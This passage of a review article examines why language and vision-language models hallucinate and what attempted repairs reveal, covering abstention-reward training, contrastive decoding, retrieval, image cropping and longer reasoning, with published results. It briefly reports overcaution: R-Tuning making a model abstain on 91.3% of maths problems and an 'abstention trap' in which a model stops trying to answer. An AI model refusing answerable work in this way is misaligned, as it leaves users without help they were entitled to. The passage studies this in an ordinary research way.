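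Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. The average was 31 for 92 descriptions of real historical events and 75 for 92 invented ones. The model could therefore distinguish the two groups to some extent, but it didn't express more doubt when answering unfamiliar questions. It used phrases such as "I do not know" in 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of answers to familiar ones, apparently because classical writers often used such phrases out of politeness.

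The lower perplexity for descriptions of real events may reflect familiar wording more than historical knowledge. These descriptions rarely appeared in full in the training text, but parts of them did. One phrase about a general marching from Longxi occurred 40 times, while key phrases from two invented events never occurred.

### Eight tests of one error

The table shows the results of eight tests on the invented error about *The Tin Harbour*. The candidates' scores are the same as before, and the other results are also invented. The token "Ruth" has a probability of 0.50.

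| Type of test | Test | Result | Does the model know the author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Ask once | "Ruth Marsden" | No |
| Behavioural | Ask six times, as Simhi and colleagues did | No right answers | No |
| Behavioural | Have the model complete a passage about the novel, as Calderon and colleagues did | "Ruth Abelard" | The fact is stored, but the model fails to recall it |
| Probabilistic | Add up the probability of correct first tokens | 0.50, above the threshold of 0.2 | Yes |
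| Probabilistic | Rank the names by the probability of writing them | K = 0.25 | Mostly no |
| Probabilistic | Rank the names by the probability of judging them correct | K = 0.75 | Partly |
| Hidden states | Rank the names with a trained probe | K = 1 | Yes, perfectly |
| Hidden states | Apply the logit lens to the middle layers | The first name of another book's author scores higher than "Ruth" | Not by this method |

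All eight results could be true of the same model. It might have memorised one sentence about the novel and be able to match the title with the author when it sees both, but be unable to reliably recall her name from the title alone. The first-token result would then be misleading, because nearly all the probability of "Ruth" comes from the full name "Ruth Marsden". Asking the question directly is the best guide to what a user will get. The passage and the probe are relevant to whether better access to stored information could correct the error, which can be tested by trying to correct it.

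## What attempted repairs reveal about the causes

If models hallucinate because training rewards guessing, changing the reward should reduce errors even if the model learns nothing new. The other explanations imply different repairs. If the model can't recall a fact, reasoning before it answers or reading a document that states the fact should help. If it has the right answer but picks the wrong token, a different way of choosing tokens should be enough. If a familiar association outweighs the evidence, subtracting that association's influence should help. If the image encoder loses small details, enlarging the picture should help, and if the language model ignores those details, directing its attention to the right region should help.

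### Training models to abstain

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how incentives affect two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by training them with reinforcement learning on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. One version of the reward gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The other version also gave −1 for an abstention, so a guess never scored worse than "I don't know".

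During training, the model responds to each question several times, and training reinforces the responses that score above the average for that question. If one of two responses is wrong and the other is an abstention, the three-way reward gives them −1 and 0, so training reinforces the abstention. The two-way reward gives both −1, so it favours neither. If one response is right and the other is an abstention, both rewards discourage abstaining.

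The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, without any documents to consult. (The last column is the remainder after right and wrong answers.)

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Imitating correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| Two-way reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

This is strong evidence that incentives affect guessing, because the last two versions differ only in the reward for abstaining. The three-way reward removed most of the errors, but almost entirely by turning them into abstentions. Even so, the model didn't just answer less often. If it had chosen at random which answers to withhold, its share of right answers would have fallen to

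40.1% × 55.0/84.6 = 26.1%

It actually fell only to 38.7%, so the model mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong. To do that, it must have had some usable signal of its own uncertainty. The effect extended beyond CRAG. Across four sets of questions, three of which were not used in training, Llama's average error rate fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its accuracy fell by about 1 point. Qwen's error rate fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its accuracy fell by 4 points.

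Kalai and colleagues predict that a large enough penalty for errors could in principle eliminate hallucination. The penalty in this experiment was modest. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, so it should answer whenever 2p − 1 exceeds the reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues varied that reward for Llama, this time with retrieved documents in the prompt:

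| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% confidence | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% confidence | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Errors fell as the reward rose, as the incentive account predicts. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors. But in the last row, only about 76% of the answers Llama gave were right. A model that answered only when its chance of being right was above 75% should have averaged considerably more than 75%, so Llama probably still made many errors with high confidence.

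A model can also have a low error rate because it rarely answers. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, a method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it has repeatedly failed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, R-Tuning cut the error rate from 16.3% to 6.4%, but the model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The three-way reward cut the error rate less, to 12.7%, but raised accuracy slightly, to 84.6%.

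The three-way reward can make a model too cautious. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when most questions produce only wrong answers and abstentions. Training then favours abstaining so consistently that the model may stop trying to answer. If every response is an abstention, there are no better responses to reinforce. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the reward according to how the model's several attempts at a question turn out. This led to more appropriate abstention than a fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets and preserved accuracy.

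### Contrasting a model's layers

Some repairs leave the model's weights alone and change how the system chooses tokens. DoLa, a method from 2023, compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. It favours tokens whose probability grows between the two, on the assumption that the upper layers add facts:

score = log p(final layer) − log p(earlier layer)

*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee et al., 2025) tested DoLa on more recent models. DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA only from 67.0% to 67.3%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers fell from 88.9% to 79.1%, but the share of informative answers rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative, so DoLa may have made the model more willing to answer rather than less knowledgeable.

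DoLa had little effect on TriviaQA because the earlier layer's predictions were almost uniform. Yu and colleagues found that they had an average entropy of 11.75. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, and spreading it equally over all of Llama-3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would give ln(128,256) ≈ 11.76. DoLa was therefore subtracting nearly the same number from every token's score, which hardly changes the tokens' order. The larger change on TruthfulQA may come from another part of the procedure, such as its penalty for repeating words.

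Yu and colleagues' own method contrasts the full model with a version that skips several layers. It greatly improved results on TruthfulQA, but the researchers used questions from that test to choose which layers to skip. On TriviaQA, it reached only 67.5%. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps DoLa's method but uses the model's attention to choose the earlier layer. This version mostly performed about as well as DoLa on a test of factual accuracy. If models often had the right answer and lost it at the output, these methods evidently failed to recover it.

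### Contrasting a clear picture with a distorted one

Visual Contrastive Decoding, or VCD, also from 2023, applies the same idea to priors. The system runs the model on the original picture and on a copy with noise added. The model should rely more on its priors when it can't see the picture clearly, so subtracting the second set of logits should weaken the prior:

new logit = (1 + α) × clear logit − α × distorted logit

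The strength α is usually 1. Suppose a photograph shows a keyboard next to a lamp, and the model is completing the caption "Next to the keyboard is a". Its logits might be:

| Token | Clear picture | Distorted picture | 2 × clear − distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| lamp | 4.6 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| cactus | 0.5 | −6.5 | 7.5 |

"Mouse" scores highest with the clear picture but almost as high with the distorted one, which suggests that it comes from the prior. The subtraction puts "lamp" above "mouse", but it also puts the absurd "cactus" first. VCD therefore excludes any token that, with the clear picture, is less than a tenth as probable as the leading token. "Cactus" is only about 1% as probable as "mouse", so the cut-off removes it and "lamp" ranks first.

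Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that VCD doesn't work this way in practice. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's questions about whether an object is in a picture. Noise didn't make the model name more absent objects; it made the model answer "No" more often. Subtracting those logits therefore favours "Yes", including when "Yes" is wrong. If the logit for "Yes" is 1 higher than the logit for "No" with the clear picture and 2 lower with the distorted one, the new difference is

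2 × 1 − (−2) = 4

and the model is more confident in its error. On a part of POPE where the model said "Yes" too rarely, VCD raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where it already said "Yes" too often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Just telling the model to answer "Yes" if possible produced gains similar to those of contrastive decoding.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that a probe on the same model could tell from layer 8 onwards whether the object was present, but VCD's correction didn't reflect this information. It moved 96.5% of the wrong "Yes" answers further toward "Yes", by about as much as it moved the correct ones. The distorted run also contained information about whether the object was there, so much of that information cancelled out in the subtraction.

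They also had three models describe pictures and counted the descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the cut-off alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The cut-off explains VCD's gain over sampling, since the cut-off alone did better than VCD in every model. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model asked about a phone that wasn't in the picture gave "Yes" a probability of 8.8% and "No" 91.2%. Sampling would be wrong 8.8% of the time, but the cut-off excludes anything below 9.12%, so the model always answers "No". When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's correction with random noise of a similar size, LLaVA's rate fell to 51.4%.

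*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports large gains on POPE from a related method. But it also sampled its answers, so the gains can't be credited to the layer contrast without a comparison with greedy decoding.

These failures don't refute the claim that priors cause hallucinations, because distorting a picture is a poor way to isolate a prior. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025) found that adding noise to the picture sometimes fails to produce the hallucinations that contrastive decoding is supposed to subtract. The success of greedy decoding does support a limited version of the claim that token choice causes hallucinations, since sampling sometimes picks a worse token than the most probable one. But half of LLaVA's descriptions still mentioned something absent from the picture under greedy decoding.

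### Supplying the answer in a document

Retrieval, in which a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, should help both when the model lacks a fact and when it has stored the fact but can't recall it. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, retrieval raised the original Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on CRAG from 40.1% to 48.8%. The error rate fell only from 44.5% to 43.5%, because the model also abstained less. Qwen2.5-7B benefited more, with accuracy rising from 30.6% to 49.0% and errors falling from 48.1% to 38.4%.

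Llama failed to make full use of the documents it had, though some errors may also have remained because the search returned poor ones. Training with the two-way reward raised its accuracy by 11.5 points when it had documents and by only 2.7 points when it didn't. Most of the 11.5-point gain probably came from using the documents better, so they must often have contained an answer that the original model missed.

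*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) treats finding evidence, deciding which source to rely on and using the evidence as separate steps. Researchers can test these steps by changing the prompt. If an error persists when they supply a verified passage directly, the search didn't cause it. If moving the passage to another part of the prompt fixes the error, the passage's original position made it harder for the model to use. Replacing the passage with a plausible but false one shows whether the model relies on whatever it receives.

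The FaithJudge ranking shows that models still make errors when given the right document, but errors were rare when Hu and colleagues put the scientists' profiles in the prompt. The profiles directly answered a narrow question, whereas a model writing a long response has many more chances to depart from its source.

Making a model rely more on a document can also make its answers less true. Context-aware decoding compares a model's predictions with and without a passage and favours the tokens that the passage made more likely. Huang points out that if the passage gives a wrong date, the method may promote that date most, making the answer more faithful to the passage but false. Telling the model where each passage came from doesn't reliably solve this problem. In one system that Huang reviews, source labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions but lowered it by 0.7 points on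 TriviaQA.

### Cropping and enlarging pictures

OpenAI (2025) says its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini crop and transform images while they think. If a system shrinks a large photograph before processing it, cropping the original gives the encoder more pixels for a small region. This should help when the first view lost detail, just as larger characters helped in Shi's test of printed text.

Cropping also removes distractions, so it could help a model that had received the detail but ignored it. Highlighting the region that a model attended to improved accuracy without adding any pixels, and shrinking pictures helped models find hidden figures in *SemVink*. Researchers could remove distractions without restoring lost detail by cropping the picture after the system had shrunk it, then enlarging the crop. If this helped as much as cropping the original, most of the errors would have come from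 how the model used the picture. The model also has to choose the right region to crop, and it may choose the wrong one if it didn't notice the detail the first time.

### Longer reasoning and factual errors

Thinking helps models recall stored facts, but models that reason more don't always make fewer factual errors. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* covers PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the results on his blog (Willison, 2025). If both published rates cover all the questions, we can also calculate how often each model gave neither a right nor a wrong answer:

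| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

On this reading, o3 gave more right answers than the older o1 but also twice as many wrong ones because it attempted far more questions. All three are reasoning models that differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* offers a better comparison because it varied how long the same model reasoned. As GPT-5-mini went from about 300 to 3,300 tokens of reasoning, its hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose by more than 15%. The rate rose by 9% for GPT-5 and 25% for gpt-oss-20b, but fell by 4.4% for Grok-3 mini. Errors increased mostly because models attempted questions they had previously left unanswered, and decreased mostly because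 models abstained more.

This is consistent with the evidence that thinking aids recall, because a model that thinks longer may find both more facts and more reasons to believe a guess. The result depends partly on how training rewards answers, so longer reasoning and abstention training could work well together.

According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI more recently reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 12.2%. These figures aren't comparable with the PersonQA results, and part of the drop could come from the model answering less often.

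### Reasoning that misdescribes the picture

With pictures, a model can reason from something that isn't there and still answer correctly. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, measured how often this kind of misdescription occurs in four reasoning models with 7 billion parameters. Claude 4 Sonnet split each model's reasoning into steps and identified the ones that described the picture. It then judged whether those descriptions were accurate, and the researchers calculated

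misdescription rate = inaccurate descriptions / all descriptions of the picture

ThinkLite-VL's misdescription rate ranged from 8.4% to 22.0% across three tests. Models with more accurate reasoning didn't reliably give more correct answers. On MMVP, which uses questions about CLIP-blind pairs, OpenVLThinker had the highest misdescription rate of the four models (11.8%) but also the highest accuracy (50.7%), while MM-Eureka had the lowest misdescription rate (6.9%) and the lowest accuracy (30.7%). A model may base its answer on a prior or on visual information missing from its written reasoning, so a correct answer isn't evidence that the reasoning described the picture correctly.

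Uppaal and colleagues then tried to repair the descriptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked each step, and when it found a misdescription, the model could rewrite that step up to three times before continuing.

| ThinkLite-VL | Misdescriptions before | Misdescriptions after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
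| MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |

The gains in accuracy suggest that some misdescriptions contribute to wrong answers. But the same repair lowered OpenVLThinker's accuracy on MMVP from 50.7% to 47.7%, even though its misdescription rate fell to 2.3%.

The models corrected 3,315 of the 5,532 steps that Claude flagged, or 60%, within three attempts. Claude's feedback was itself a source of information, so these corrections don't prove that the models had the visual information all along. If a model writes that there is a dog in the picture and is told that this is wrong, it can remove the dog without rechecking the image. When ThinkLite-VL had to find its own mistakes on MMVP, its misdescription rate fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%, and its accuracy fell too. A model can also keep misusing a detail that it has, so the other 40% isn't clear evidence that the encoder lost the information.

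The rates also depend on Claude's judgement. Its counts of misdescriptions correlated at 0.69 with those of two human annotators, which is acceptable but far from perfect. Two Claude models may also share blind spots, so the second could miss the same misdescriptions as the first.

### When a repair works for another reason

A repair can succeed without removing the cause of an error. A document that names the Boardwalk would help a model that never learned where Oasis first played as much as one that learned it but couldn't recall it. Abstention training reduces errors whatever the source of the model's uncertainty, so its success doesn't show that bad incentives caused that uncertainty. The edits by Ruscio and Thompson that raised the correct token's support are an extreme case, because they could make the model output the right token even if it held no information about the answer.

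Repairs are more informative when researchers know beforehand what the model has stored. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered a much larger share of the facts that models had stored than of those they hadn't. That difference is much stronger evidence of failed recall than an overall rise in accuracy would be. Researchers could test decoding methods the same way by checking whether the errors these methods correct are mostly on facts that the model can produce when the question is worded differently.

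| Explanation | Repair that should help | Observed result |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards guessing | Penalise errors more than abstentions | Llama-3.1-8B's errors fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, almost entirely through abstention |
| The model can't recall a stored fact | Let the model think | Thinking recovered many stored facts, but reasoning for longer often increased errors |
| The model lacks the fact or can't recall it | Supply documents | Accuracy rose in both models; errors fell clearly in Qwen2.5-7B and hardly at all in Llama-3.1-8B |
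| The model has the answer but chooses another token | Change the decoding method | DoLa and PruneCD raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA by half a point or less; greedy decoding produced fewer false descriptions than sampling |
| A prior outweighs the evidence | Subtract the prior's influence | VCD strengthened most of the wrong "Yes" answers, but it didn't isolate the prior |
| The encoder loses visual detail | Enlarge the relevant part | Larger characters made much more text readable for Qwen3-VL-8B |
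| The language model ignores visual detail | Increase attention to the right region | This corrected 25.2% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors in which probes had found the evidence |
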